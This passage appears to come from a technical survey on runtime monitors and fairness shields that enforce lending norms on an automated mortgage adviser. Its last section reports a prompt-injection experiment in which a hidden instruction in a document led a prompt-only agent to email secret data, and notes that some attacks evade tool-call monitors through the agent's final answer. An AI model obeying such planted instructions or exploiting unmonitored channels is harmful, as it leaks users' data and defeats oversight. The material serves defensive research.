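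The 30% norm is also a safety property, which a monitor can enforce by blocking a wrongful refusal or turning it into a grant. But the original wording refers to *expected* income. Customer B from the first morning earns $4,000 a month and would pay $1,100, or 27.5%. If B's household plans to work part-time and live on 75% of that income, the expected income is $3,000 and the payments are 36.7% of it, so the adviser may refuse. The monitor can calculate this only if the trace includes the plans, which the tax-agency norm excludes. A monitor for both norms therefore has to use current income, or a forecast based on tax data alone.

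The interest norm caps every quoted rate at 1.5 times the latest central bank rate. It can be checked only if the trace includes the central bank's announcements. Customer A's 3.5% complies only if the central bank rate was at least 2.33% that morning. The monitor can block a higher quote or lower it to the cap.

When the central bank rate is zero, the cap allows only rates of 0% or less. The monitor can still formally enforce the cap, because it always has an acceptable rate to release, but the bank would earn no interest on the loan. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out this problem and consider adding 2 percentage points to the central bank rate instead, which they think might be too loose to guarantee much fairness. Read as a cap, this alternative is looser than the original only while the central bank rate is below 4%. At a central bank rate of 6%, it allows up to 8%, while the original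 allows up to 9%.

The interest norm would become unenforceable if it covered existing loans as well as new quotes, so that no customer may ever be paying more than 1.5 times the current central bank rate. If the central bank cut its rate from 2% to 1%, every loan at 3% would immediately exceed the new limit of 1.5%. The monitor can observe the cut but cannot prevent it, so the norm is unenforceable by the condition of Basin and colleagues. To make it enforceable, the bank would have to allow itself time to adjust the loans.

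"Every refusal carries a reason" is a safety property whose bad prefixes end with an unexplained refusal. The monitor can hold back each refusal until the adviser supplies a reason. It should probably not supply one itself, because inserting "you do not meet our lending criteria" into every letter would satisfy the norm without telling customers why they were refused. A stricter norm could list the acceptable reasons and require each to match the application, so that "your payments would exceed 30% of your income" may appear only when the application's figures support it. Even this norm would not guarantee that the stated reason is the real one.

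### Warnings and deadlines

The norm against sudden policy changes is harder to write down, because a policy covers every application the adviser could receive, while a trace contains only the ones it did receive. If the policy consists of explicit settings, such as the 30% figure, the bank can record each change and each public notice as events. The norm then becomes "no change takes effect unless the bank announced it at least 30 days earlier". This is a safety property that imposes a minimum wait, so a monitor that can only block actions can enforce it by keeping the old setting in place.

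The assumption that the settings determine the decisions is weak, because retraining a neural network could change thousands of decisions without changing any listed setting. The bank could treat every retraining as a policy change, but it would then also have to announce many retrainings that affect no one.

Alternatively, the monitor could compare decisions and require that people with the same data who apply within 30 days of each other get the same answer. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2018) describes earlier work by Heidari and Krause that uses a similar time window. But if somebody with the same data applies every day, a grant on Monday forces a grant on Tuesday, which forces another on Wednesday, and the bank can never change its policy for such customers, even with a year's notice. The norm therefore needs an exception that restarts the comparison once a notice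 period has ended.

"Every application is followed by a decision" is a liveness property, and an edit automaton cannot enforce it without altering some compliant traces. *Event Systems and Access Control* proposes treating obligations in general as liveness properties, as a first approximation, but notes that a deadline is sometimes more natural. A fourteen-day deadline makes the norm a safety property, but to enforce it the monitor needs a clock and the power to issue decisions.

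The monitor must also be able to act when the adviser attempts nothing, for example because it has crashed. An edit automaton can't do this because it only responds to actions that the adviser attempts. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, gives a sound algorithm for monitors that can act on their own initiative. The rules are written in a logic that can express time limits and refer to individual data items. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) extends the range of rules that such monitors can handle, for example to rules involving totals, and presents a tool called EnfGuard that enforced realistic policies in six benchmarks.

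On day fourteen, the monitor can grant the loans that the 30% norm covers, but the bank has to choose a default decision for everyone else. Sending "your application is receiving attention" would meet the deadline only if the norm counts that as a decision, and in that case the bank could send it to every applicant on the first day.

### The similar-customers norm

The most intricate norm concerns fairness between customers. Customers in the same five-year age bracket whose monthly incomes differ by at most $100 should get the same decision on loans that differ by at most $5,000. This norm is a safety property if the adviser's whole log counts as one trace.

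Speed is no longer a serious obstacle to comparing each decision with all previous ones to detect violations, although Aler Tubella and colleagues worried that this would be very inefficient. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores past decisions and searches them for similar inputs with dissimilar outputs. It took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision, even for an image classifier with more than 350 million parameters and about 150,000 input values. A mortgage application has far fewer input values. When Clemont finds a violation, it lists the earlier decisions that conflict with the new one so that people can examine them, but it does not change any decisions.

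Preventing violations is different. Suppose three customers in the same age bracket want the same loan, with payments of $1,600 a month. The payments exceed 30% of each customer's income, so the 30% norm does not apply.

| Customer | Monthly income | Decision | Similar to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5,000 | grant | C |
| B | $5,150 | refusal | C |
| C | $5,080 | ? | A and B |

The incomes of A and B differ by $150, so the adviser breaks no rule by treating them differently. Then C applies, with an income $80 above A's and $70 below B's. If the adviser grants C the loan, it treats C differently from B, and if it refuses, it treats C differently from A.

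The same thing happens even if the adviser instead refuses A and grants a loan to B, who earns more, because C still falls between them. Any sensible income threshold might produce these two decisions.

A larger gap between A and B does not help, because more customers can fill it. The argument works for any two people in the same age bracket:

1. Suppose the adviser has given one of them a loan and refused the other.
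2. Imagine a line of customers between them, in which each person's income is within $100 of the next person's and each loan is within $5,000 of the next.
3. Suppose all these customers apply, in any order, and the adviser has to answer them. If it treated every pair of neighbours alike, the grant at one end of the line would carry through to the other end, where there is a refusal.
4. So at least one pair of neighbours must have received different decisions, which breaks the norm.

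For example, a 41-year-old who earns $2,000 a month might ask for $400,000, and a 44-year-old who earns $20,000 might ask for $50,000. It takes a chain of 179 people to connect them. A monitor must therefore give both the same decision if it has to answer every applicant and guarantee the norm no matter who applies, so the first decision in each age bracket determines all the others in that bracket.

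This would be impractical for a bank, but the monitor could be more selective if some applicants were guaranteed never to appear. For example, if no one in the bracket earns between $5,500 and $5,700, it can treat applicants on either side of that gap differently. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues use a looser standard that suits detection. They judge only the decisions the system has made, so a system with a sharp boundary complies as long as no two similar applicants fall on opposite sides of it. Compliance then depends on who applies, so a bank has no guarantee in advance.

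### Bands, one-sided comparisons and lotteries

Fixed income bands break the chain. Suppose one band runs from $5,000 to $5,099 and the next from $5,100 to $5,199, loans are banded similarly, and only people in the same income and loan bands must get the same decision. A and C now share an income band, so C gets a loan regardless of B's refusal. The monitor can enforce this norm by repeating the first decision made in each combination of bands.

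The bands weaken the norm. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) observes that a classifier that is fair under one definition of similarity remains fair under any narrower one. Two people in the same $100 band always have incomes within $100 of each other, but people within $100 of each other can be in different bands, so the bank might lend to somebody who earns $5,099 and refuse somebody who earns $5,100. The original norm already has such cutoffs, since a 44-year-old and a 45-year-old can fall in different age brackets. Wider bands create fewer cutoffs, but force the bank to treat people with less similar incomes alike.

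Another solution is Gupta and Kamble's "fairness in hindsight". The bank must treat each applicant at least about as well as similar people who applied earlier, but it may treat the new applicant better. Adapted to the mortgage norm, this means never refusing anyone who is similar to an earlier customer who got a loan. C is similar to A, so the adviser grants C a loan. B may feel aggrieved, but B's refusal was fair by the standard of the decisions made up to then. The adviser can always comply with this rule, because granting a loan is always permitted.

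For yes-or-no decisions, though, granting one loan can require the bank to grant others. Once C has a loan, B can reapply and must get one, because B's income is only $70 higher than C's. Someone who earns $5,240 is then entitled to a loan because B has one. With enough applicants, a single grant eventually entitles everyone in the age bracket to a loan, and the bank can never tighten its policy again.

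Gupta and Kamble avoid some of this by letting the bank vary the amount it lends. Their algorithm starts with small loans for everyone, learns who tends to repay, and then lends more where that seems justified. They compare this with a two-sided norm, under which similar people must get similar amounts whenever they apply. Suppose a bank in a new market does not yet know whether young customers default more often. Under the two-sided norm, whatever it lends to its first 18-year-old it must also lend to every later one, even if the amount turns out to be a mistake. They prove that, except in trivial cases, the bank's losses from such early mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of customers. The one-sided norm lets the losses grow more slowly under a broad range of conditions.

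A lottery removes sharp boundaries in a different way. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) introduced the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment and applied it to the probabilities of each decision. Suppose the adviser chooses an income cutoff between $5,000 and $6,000, with every value equally likely. A then has no chance of a loan, C has an 8% chance and B has a 15% chance. The chances of any two customers whose incomes are $100 apart differ by at most 10 percentage points.

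*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (Wu, Chen and Liu, 2022) showed that treating similar people similarly requires some randomness, unless everyone is treated alike. If people's data can vary continuously, any yes-or-no rule that does not treat everyone alike will give different decisions to some people who are almost identical. If the bank instead draws one rule at random from N such rules, there are still almost identical people who will get different decisions with a probability of at least 1/N. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (Zuo and Khalili, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for applicants who can improve their scores with effort. With a fixed cutoff, people just within reach of it make the effort and succeed, while people slightly further away do not try. A random cutoff can smooth out this difference if it is not too concentrated in any narrow range. The paper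 also gives a method for finding the most accurate random cutoff that meets this condition.

But the lottery does not satisfy the 2019 norm, which requires the same decision and not just a similar chance. If the adviser draws one cutoff for everybody, some neighbours will still fall on opposite sides of it. If it draws a new one for each customer, even identical customers can get different decisions, and a refused customer has a reason to keep reapplying. The bank could let the monitor run the lottery, which would guarantee the probabilities by design but might not reassure a customer who was refused.

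All these versions assume that somebody has defined similarity well. *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024), a paper on discrimination testing, calls similarity circular because one has to decide what makes people equal before showing that they were treated unequally. Aler Tubella and colleagues note that if the bank compares expected income over ten years instead of one, it favours people with permanent jobs over those on temporary contracts. A monitor would enforce the one-year or the ten-year comparison equally well.

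### When stopping breaks a norm

Enforcing a norm by halting the system relies on stopping being harmless, which is true for prohibitions. But fairness between the bank and the customer also includes a duty to give mortgages to people who can afford them. Aler Tubella and colleagues state the 30% norm first as a duty to award an affordable mortgage, and later as only a prohibition on refusing one. An adviser that never answers satisfies the prohibition but fails in the duty to every customer the norm covers.

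Suppose the monitor shuts down the adviser at 10:30 to prevent it from refusing B. A customer who needs an answer by Friday to complete a house purchase may lose the house, even though the trace contains no violation of the 30% norm. Stopping also treats customers unequally, because someone whose application is identical to A's but arrives at 11:00 gets no answer, while A has a loan. If silence counts as a decision under the similar-customers norm, the monitor has broken that norm by stopping the adviser.

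The bank must therefore choose a fallback for each norm, and the safest choice depends on what the value requires. For the tax-agency norm, deleting the forbidden data and continuing is usually better than stopping. If the system wrongly refuses a loan, granting it is better. When the right answer is unclear, passing the case to an employee may be best, provided the employee responds in time.

An employee who receives C's application faces the same dilemma as the monitor, but might think of reopening B's case. If the norm compared only decisions currently in force, the bank could give C a loan and then grant B one too. The monitor could do the same if the bank allowed it to revise old decisions. Only denials could be reversed this way, since the bank can hardly take back A's loan after A has bought the house.

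### Norms that conflict

A bank that must answer every applicant cannot always satisfy both the 30% norm and a cap on its total lending. A limit on individual loans can create the same conflict. Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest that the bank might grant a mortgage if it is less than 70% of the property's forced-sale value, because the bank could then recover its money if the customer stopped paying. Suppose the bank also treats this figure as a limit. Customer D asks for 90% of the property's value, with payments that would be 25% of D's income.

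- If the adviser grants the loan, it breaks the 70% limit.
- If it refuses, it breaks the 30% norm.
- If it does neither for fourteen days, it misses the deadline.

Any two of these norms are compatible. Without the deadline the adviser can stay silent, without the 70% limit it can grant the loan, and without the 30% norm it can refuse. A halting monitor could not enforce the deadline, so the conflict among all three norms is consistent with Schneider's result that halting monitors can be combined freely.

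The other norms conflict in less obvious ways. When the central bank rate is zero and the bank must answer everyone who qualifies, the interest cap and the 30% norm together oblige it to give them interest-free loans. The bank could not then satisfy a further norm requiring it to cover its costs. The similar-customers norm causes a worse conflict if the bank must answer everyone. It requires a single decision for each age bracket, and the 30% norm requires that decision to be a grant as soon as one person in the bracket qualifies. The bank must then lend even to people whose payments would exceed their income.

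Before using the adviser, a bank can look for such conflicts by combining the norms and checking whether the monitor always has an acceptable answer. Pinisetty and colleagues repair some rules by forbidding the steps that lead to a dead end. Repairing the similar-customers norm this way would forbid B's refusal, and eventually every difference within an age bracket. The repaired norm would be enforceable but useless, which suggests that the bank should change the original norm instead.

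For D, the bank could rank the norms and apply the 30% norm only when the loan is within the 70% limit. The combined rule is easy to enforce, but the guarantee no longer covers customers like D. Alternatively, the bank could follow a remark by Aler Tubella and colleagues that the 30% norm only forbids refusals based on that criterion. The adviser could then refuse D because the property is worth too little, but not because D earns too little. This removes the conflict, but the monitor must then check why the adviser refused, and its only evidence is the reason given in the letter.

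The table assumes that the monitor can observe every event the norm mentions.

| Norm | What the trace must satisfy | Class | What the monitor must be able to do | Assumption that could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-agency data only | No forbidden item reaches the adviser | Safety | Delete or block inputs | The monitor controls every route into the adviser |
| No refusal below 30% | No refusal follows an application with payments under 30% of income | Safety | Block refusals; replace them if the customer must get the loan | The income figure is correct |
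| Interest cap | No quoted rate exceeds 1.5 times the latest central bank rate | Safety | Block or lower quotes | The central bank rate stays well above zero |
| No sudden policy change | No setting changes without 30 days' notice | Safety | Block changes | The settings determine the decisions |
| Every applicant eventually gets an answer | A decision follows every application | Liveness | Issue decisions by a deadline, which enforces a stricter norm | Some deadline is acceptable |
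| Answer within fourteen days | A decision follows every application within fourteen days | Safety | Read a clock and issue decisions unprompted | The default decision is acceptable |
| Every refusal carries a reason | No refusal leaves without a reason | Safety | Hold back refusals | The stated reason is the real one |
| Similar customers, same decision | No two similar customers get different decisions | Safety | Block decisions; if everyone must get an answer, impose one decision per age bracket | The bank can accept one decision per bracket |
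| Same bands, same decision | No two customers in the same bands get different decisions | Safety | Replace decisions | The edges between bands are acceptable |
| No worse than similar earlier customers | No refusal follows a grant to a similar customer | Safety | Block refusals; turn them into grants if everyone must get an answer | The bank can afford for grants to spread |

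## Enforcing fairness between groups at run time, 2023 to 2026

Norms about groups leave the bank free to treat any two individuals differently, so they avoid the chain of neighbours that makes the similar-customers norm so restrictive. A common group norm, demographic parity, limits the difference between groups' acceptance rates. If the mortgage adviser grants loans to 60% of men and 52% of women, the gap is 8 percentage points, which is within a limit of 10. Computer scientists have built monitors that estimate such gaps while a system runs, and shields that keep them within a limit.

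### Estimating bias while a system runs

A monitor can calculate the acceptance gap in the adviser's log by counting. It needs statistics to estimate anything the log does not contain, such as the credit scores of people who have not applied. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, designed a monitor that makes such estimates. In their lending example, a customer's score rises by one point after repaying a loan, falls by one after a default, and stays the same after a refusal. The monitor estimates the current difference between two groups' average scores. After each customer, it reports an interval that contains the true difference with probability at least 1 − δ, or 95% if δ is 0.05.

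The monitor cannot simply average the scores it observes, because the bank's loans keep changing them. It corrects for this in three steps:

1. From each customer's score, subtract the total change in the group's average since monitoring began.
2. Average the results to estimate where the group started.
3. Add the total change back to estimate where the group is now.

Suppose a group has ten members. Three apply in turn, with scores of 5, 6 and 4, and the first two repay. Each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1, so subtracting the earlier increases from each score gives 5, 5.9 and 3.8. Their mean is 4.9, and adding back 0.2 gives an estimated group average of 5.1 at the time of the third application.

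Three customers are far too few for a useful interval. Under Henzinger and colleagues' formula, the monitor needs 10,000 customers from each group to estimate the difference to within about 0.6 points at 95% confidence if scores run from 0 to 10. Halving that error takes four times as many customers. The monitor doesn't need a model of the bank's policy or a prediction of who will repay, but somebody has to specify how each event changes the scores.

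In a simulation, a bank that only maximised its own reward produced a fairer distribution of credit scores than a bank that also gave eligible customers in both groups an equal chance of a loan. The second policy can lead to more defaults in the disadvantaged group, and each default lowers the borrower's score.

In *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) estimate the bias of the decisions themselves, including violations of demographic parity. They assume that the system behaves like a Markov chain, a random process whose next step depends only on its current state. Their monitors give two kinds of error bound. With a pointwise 95% bound, each interval the monitor reports has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so a bank that checks every day should expect some wrong intervals. With a uniform 95% bound, the chance that any interval is ever wrong is at most 5%.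 A regulator who plans to act the first time an interval shows a violation needs a uniform bound.

These monitors only report, as does the tool that Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present in *FairMon*. It lets users write fairness norms as conditional probabilities, such as the probability of a loan given that the customer is a woman. They designed it for lending, hiring and criminal justice, to support the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires.

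### Fairness shields

In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) went from estimating bias to preventing it. For each customer, their shield receives the customer's group, the adviser's recommendation and a penalty for changing that recommendation, then makes the final decision. It never receives the customer's income or the size of the loan. The penalty can be the same for everyone or reflect how confident the adviser is.

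For demographic parity the shield keeps four counters: the number of men who have applied, the number of men with loans, and the same two numbers for women. From these it calculates

gap = | men with loans / men who applied − women with loans / women who applied |.

If one group has no applicants yet, the gap counts as zero. Under the norm, the gap must not exceed the limit after a fixed number of customers T, called the horizon. This is a safety property of the log, because any violation is visible after T decisions.

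A shield could always satisfy the norm by refusing everyone. Cano and colleagues therefore choose, among the shields that meet the limit in every run, the one with the lowest expected total penalty for changed decisions.

They find it by working backwards from the last customer. Let v be the lowest expected cost from some point onwards. After the last customer, v is 0 if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. At any earlier point,

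v(now) = Σ P(next customer) × min{ v(after keeping the recommendation), c + v(after changing it) },

where the sum covers every combination of group, recommendation and cost c. The infinite value makes the limit hard, since the shield will pay any finite cost to avoid a step that could leave it with no acceptable decision later.

A hiring example from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), adapted here to mortgages, shows the last two steps of this calculation. The horizon is 50 customers, and the limit is 20 percentage points. After 48 customers, 12 of 24 women and 17 of 24 men have loans, a gap of 20.8 points. The shield allows this gap because the limit applies only after customer 50. Customer 49 is a man, and the adviser recommends a loan.

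| Customer 49 (a man) | Customer 50 | Final gap if customer 50 gets a loan | Final gap if customer 50 does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| loan | woman | 20.0 | 24.0 |
| loan | man | 23.1 | 19.2 |
| refusal | woman | 16.0 | 20.0 |
| refusal | man | 19.2 | 15.4 |

If the shield refuses customer 49, every outcome is within the limit, so it can leave the last decision to the adviser. If it grants him the loan, it must then grant the last customer a loan if that customer is a woman and refuse if he is a man. Suppose the adviser recommends loans and refusals equally often, and changing the last recommendation carries a penalty of 1. The expected penalty for granting customer 49 his loan is then 0.5. The shield grants it if he is a strong applicant whose refusal would carry a penalty of 0.9, but refuses it if he is a borderline applicant whose refusal would carry a penalty of 0.3.

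This shield is sound but not transparent. If the adviser had then recommended a loan for a woman, the final gap would have been exactly 20 points without intervention, but the shield would already have refused the borderline man. Minimising expected interference is a weaker standard than leaving every compliant trace unchanged.

The program needs to calculate v only once for each combination of the four counters, because traces with the same counters have the same v. Each counter lies between 0 and 100, so there are at most 101⁴, or about 104 million, combinations. Even with a single cost, each customer has eight possible combinations of group, recommendation and decision, so there are about 10⁹⁰ traces of 100 customers, far too many to calculate v for each one. Using the counters makes the work grow polynomially with the horizon instead of exponentially. Computing a shield for 100 customers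 took about a second.

The calculation uses the probability of each kind of customer, which a bank can only estimate. A poor estimate makes the shield less efficient, but the fairness guarantee still holds as long as the estimate gives a nonzero probability to every kind of customer who could appear.

The guarantee can be demanding when customers arrive in an unusual order. Suppose the limit is 10 points over 100 customers and the first 99 are men. The last customer could be a woman, which would make the acceptance rate for women either 0% or 100%. To be able to meet the limit in that case, the shield must have given loans to at most 9 of the men or at least 90. Cano and colleagues expect such sequences to be rare in most applications.

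They tested the shields on four standard datasets: Adult (predicting income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. The groups differed by race, gender or age, and the limits were 5, 10, 15 and 20 points. Besides demographic parity, they enforced equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who deserve acceptance according to the dataset, such as borrowers who would repay. The classifiers never exceeded the limit with a shield, but without one they exceeded it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity.

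The loss of accuracy varied widely. With a limit of 10 points, the average loss for demographic parity was below 9% for every dataset and classifier. For equal opportunity, it ranged from under 2% to about 60%, and it always exceeded 50% on German Credit. Relaxing the limit to 20 points reduced the German Credit losses to between about 25% and 38%. If a shield reduces accuracy this much, a bank might reasonably decide to replace the classifier. However, Cano Córdoba points out that these figures measure accuracy against the labels in the datasets, which may be biased.

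### Repeating the guarantee every quarter

A bank does not stop after 100 customers. Suppose a regulator calculates the gap at the end of every quarter, using all decisions since the bank introduced the adviser. Reusing the same shield each quarter can fail badly, even though each quarter complies by itself:

- In the first quarter, 1 man and 49 women apply, and nobody gets a loan. The gap is zero.
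- In the second quarter, 49 men and 1 woman apply, and everybody gets a loan. The gap is zero again.
- Over both quarters, 49 of 50 men and 1 of 50 women have loans. The gap is 96 points.

Cano Córdoba proves that reusing the shield is safe if each group has the same number of applicants in every period. The experiments never met this condition, so this method's results in the table below are evidence that it often works, not a guarantee.

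A second method keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band, such as 50% to 60%. If the rates stay in the band every quarter, they are also in the band overall, so the gap between the groups never exceeds 10 points. This method needs enough applicants from both groups, because with only three applicants the possible rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, none of which is in this band. For a band 10 points wide, ten or more applicants per group each quarter are enough.

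The third method computes a new shield at the start of each period, taking past decisions into account. Cano and colleagues ran all three methods for ten periods of 50 people each.

| Method | Runs that met the method's conditions (demographic parity / equal opportunity) | Runs within the limit (demographic parity / equal opportunity) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the same shield | 0% / 0% | 95.7% / 100% |
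| Keep each rate in a band | 43.8% / 4.1% | 83.1% / 56.4% |
| Compute a new shield each period | 100% / 49.8% | 100% / 100% |

Computing a new shield worked best, but Cano Córdoba acknowledges that even this method fails on some rare traces. For example, suppose the loan approval rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and so far 1 of 2 men and 49 of 98 women have loans. In the next period of 100 customers, the first 99 are women. If the last is also a woman, the rate for women must end within 5 points of the men's 50%. If the last is a man, the rate for men becomes 33% or 67%, and the rate for women must be within 5 points of one of those. No rate for women satisfies both cases, and the shield must decide on the first 99 customers before it observes the last. When the shield can no longer guarantee the limit, it stops intervening until the next period.

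### Energy shields

The third method often keeps the gap just inside the limit, where a regulator might tolerate it but would not want it to stay. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) separates values tolerable in the short term from values desirable in the long term. In its example, an online platform shows each visitor one advertisement, from company A or company B. Both companies bid the same amount, so A's share should approach 50%. After an initial period, it should also stay between 40% and 60%.

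The short-term requirement is called running fairness, and the long-term one is called limit fairness. Running fairness is a safety property, because once the share leaves the permitted range, nothing can undo the violation. Limit fairness is a liveness property, because after any finite number of advertisements the platform can still bring the share back towards 50%.

A simple shield could intervene only when the next advertisement would take the share out of range. If A has had 40 of the first 100 advertisements, another one for B would reduce A's share to 40/101, or 39.6%, so the shield shows A's advertisement instead. This enforces running fairness but not limit fairness, because if the platform chooses A only 30% of the time, A's share will stay close to 40% indefinitely. A shield that always alternated between A and B would satisfy both requirements with certainty, but it would ignore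 the platform's choices.

An energy shield intervenes at random, and more often when the share is further from a chosen value called the pivot. When the share μ is below the pivot, the shield leaves A's advertisements alone and replaces each of B's with probability ζ(μ). The function ζ, named after energy in physics, is zero at the pivot and rises on both sides of it. If the platform chooses A with probability p, the next advertisement is A's with probability

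p + (1 − p) × ζ(μ).

A's share settles where it equals this probability. For a platform with p = 0.3 to settle at 0.5, ζ(0.5) must be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.286, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 = 0.5. The pivot must then be above 50%, since the shield does nothing at the pivot. In the long run, the shield changes 20% of the advertisements, which is the difference between the platform's 30% and the 50% target.

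The paper proves that the share converges to the target with probability 1. Except for a set of runs with total probability zero, every run reaches a point after which A's share stays between, say, 49% and 51% for ever. But an unlucky run can always take longer, so there is no date by which all runs are guaranteed to have reached that point, and a regulator could not write one into a licence.

For the short term, the paper limits the probability that the share is outside a range from L to U after t decisions, where μ* is the value it converges to:

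P(outside) ≤ exp(−t(L − μ*)²/32) + exp(−t(U − μ*)²/32).

This bound is very conservative. For a range of 40% to 60% and a target of 50%, it falls below 5% only after about 11,800 advertisements. To give useful guarantees sooner, the procedure for designing a shield calculates exact probabilities for an initial stretch and uses the bound only after that.

Both results assume that the platform's choices are independent and that p is fixed and known. The short-term bound also requires p to lie within the permitted range, which excludes the platform with p = 0.3. If p is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it from past choices and the share still converges. If p is unknown and keeps changing, for instance when somebody retrains the model, no shield can ensure convergence without largely ignoring the platform's choices. An energy shield that is aggressive enough can still keep the share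 within a wider interval in the long run.

The same method works for the acceptance gap between two groups. Suppose the mortgage adviser recommends loans for 70% of men and 40% of women. To close the gap, the shield has to reverse about 23% of the men's loans and 23% of the women's refusals, which brings both acceptance rates to about 54%. The short-term bound is weaker when one group is small, because that group's acceptance rate takes longer to settle.

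*Energy Shields for Fairness* compares energy shields with two of the earlier shields over 500 decisions on the COMPAS, Adult and German Credit datasets. All the shields had a limit of 15 points, and the energy shields also had a long-term target of 7.5 points. The figures are averages over 18 combinations of dataset, group and training method.

| Shield | Gap after 500 decisions | Decisions changed |
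|---|---|---|
| Energy shield | 2.6 points | 24.7 |
| Same shield reused | 3.6 points | 23.5 |
| New shield each period | 7.2 points | 5.9 |

The energy shields achieved the smallest gap, but the shields recomputed each period also met their limit, with about a quarter as many interventions. In one of the 18 combinations, the energy shield changed less than one decision per run and finished with an average gap of 9.5 points, above its long-term target.

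### A fair record from an unfair adviser

All these shields guarantee a property of the record of decisions, but the adviser making the recommendations can remain as biased as before. In the last mortgage example, it still recommends loans for 70% of men and 40% of women, so the gap would return if the bank removed the shield.

Conversely, an unbiased adviser can produce an unequal record. Suppose it ignores sex and decides every loan by tossing a fair coin. After 50 men and 50 women have applied, there is a 27% chance that the gap between their approval rates exceeds 10 points. A shield with that limit would override the adviser to correct a gap that arose by chance. Some of the violations by unshielded classifiers in the experiments may also have been due to chance, so the figures of 44% and 65% do not directly measure how biased the classifiers were.

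Equal acceptance rates also do not show whether the loans went to the best-qualified applicants in each group. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by lending to the best-qualified men and to women chosen at random. Basing the shield's intervention costs on the adviser's confidence reduces this problem, because the shield then favours changing borderline decisions. If the costs are the same for everybody, as in the 2024 experiments, they do not make the shield any less likely to reject a strong applicant than a borderline one.

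The shield narrows the gap between groups by changing decisions about individuals because of their group. Customer 49, a borderline male applicant, lost his loan, but a woman with an identical application would have kept hers. The shield therefore violates the norm that changing only an applicant's recorded sex must not change the decision, and it cannot work if that entry is hidden. The man might also have got his loan if he had applied a week earlier, when the gap was smaller. The bank has to decide whether a balanced total justifies this treatment.

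Waiting to intervene until the limit is close can make the outcome worse. In Cano Córdoba's original example, a company needs a customer service team balanced between speakers of two languages. If it follows a biased recommendation system for as long as possible, it may have to reject many qualified speakers of one language at the end. A shield that plans ahead can spread its interventions over the whole period and concentrate them on borderline candidates.

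Cano and colleagues suggest that where people make the final decisions, a shield could adjust the AI system's recommendations before those people see them. The guarantee would then cover only the recommendations, because an employee could reject the adjusted ones and produce a gap of any size between groups.

The shields' guarantees also depend on the assumption that earlier decisions do not change the mix of applicants. Lending can break this assumption, as the simulation by Henzinger and colleagues illustrates. A shield could keep acceptance rates equal between groups every quarter while defaults widened the gap in credit scores. A bank could detect this by running Henzinger and colleagues' monitor alongside the shield, but it would then have to decide whether the gap in acceptance rates or the gap in credit scores matters more.

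### Outcomes the bank never observes

Equal opportunity avoids some objections to demographic parity, because it does not require the bank to lend to people who cannot repay. But to enforce it, the shield needs data on which customers would have repaid. Cano and colleagues assume that the shield receives each person's true outcome after the decision, and in their experiments the datasets supplied these outcomes. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only after making the loan, perhaps years later, and it never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid.

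Leaving out the unknown cases makes the norm meaningless. Only people who received a loan can repay it, so among customers known to have repaid, the acceptance rate is 100% for both men and women. The gap would be zero even if the adviser had refused all but one of the creditworthy women.

The bank could estimate the missing outcomes, but the limit would then apply to the estimates, and a model trained on the bank's past loans might repeat the adviser's bias. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of the customers it would otherwise refuse and record how many repay. This would provide real evidence about those customers, but some would default. Even then, the bank could say only with a certain level of confidence that it had met the limit for equal opportunity, whereas it can verify demographic parity by counting.

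## Rules on the tool calls of language-model agents, 2025 and 2026

Suppose the bank replaces its mortgage adviser with a language-model agent that talks to customers. The agent can refuse a loan in countless ways, from "we are unable to lend to you" to "have you considered renting?" A monitor that reads these messages needs a classifier to recognise a refusal, and classifiers make mistakes. To record a decision or move money, however, the agent has to make a tool call, which is a structured request to other software. A refusal might look like this:

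decide(customer: B, result: refused)

The call contains the name of an operation and its arguments in fixed fields. The software around the agent receives the call before the operation runs, so a monitor can look up B's income and payment, check the 30% rule by arithmetic, and block the call if it breaks the rule.

Written instructions to an agent are less reliable than monitoring its tool calls. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise a document that contained a hidden instruction to email top-secret data to an outsider. An agent instructed in its prompt not to leak data sent the data in all five trials. When a monitor checked the agent's tool calls, no data leaked in five trials of each of three configurations. The monitored agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

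A monitor that checks only tool calls does not check everything the agent writes. If the agent tells B in conversation that applying would be pointless, B may never apply, and the calls will include no refusal. Palumbo and colleagues also tested their monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. The few attacks that still succeeded did so through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor did not check.

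### What a gate can enforce

The gate that Ray studies decides on each call before it takes effect, and cannot undo a call it has allowed. Ray's first theorem assumes that software can evaluate every term in the policy without error. It applies to any policy that permits at least one trace:

A gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the policy's bad prefixes.

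The memory has a finite set of states, a fixed number of registers that store data such as an account number, and counters, which can include one for each recipient.

One direction is straightforward. The gate records the calls it has allowed and blocks any call that would complete a bad prefix. A blocked call has no outside effect, so the trace stays free of bad prefixes. An agent that complies with the policy never proposes such a call, so the gate never interferes with it.

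For the other direction, if the policy is not a safety property, some infinite trace breaks it even though every finite prefix of that trace has a permitted continuation. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of this trace one at a time.

1. The first action is also the start of some compliant trace. Ray's version of transparency forbids the gate to alter any step of a compliant trace, so the gate must allow it.
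2. The first two actions are also the start of a compliant trace, perhaps a different one. The gate cannot know which trace the agent will follow, so it must allow the second action too.
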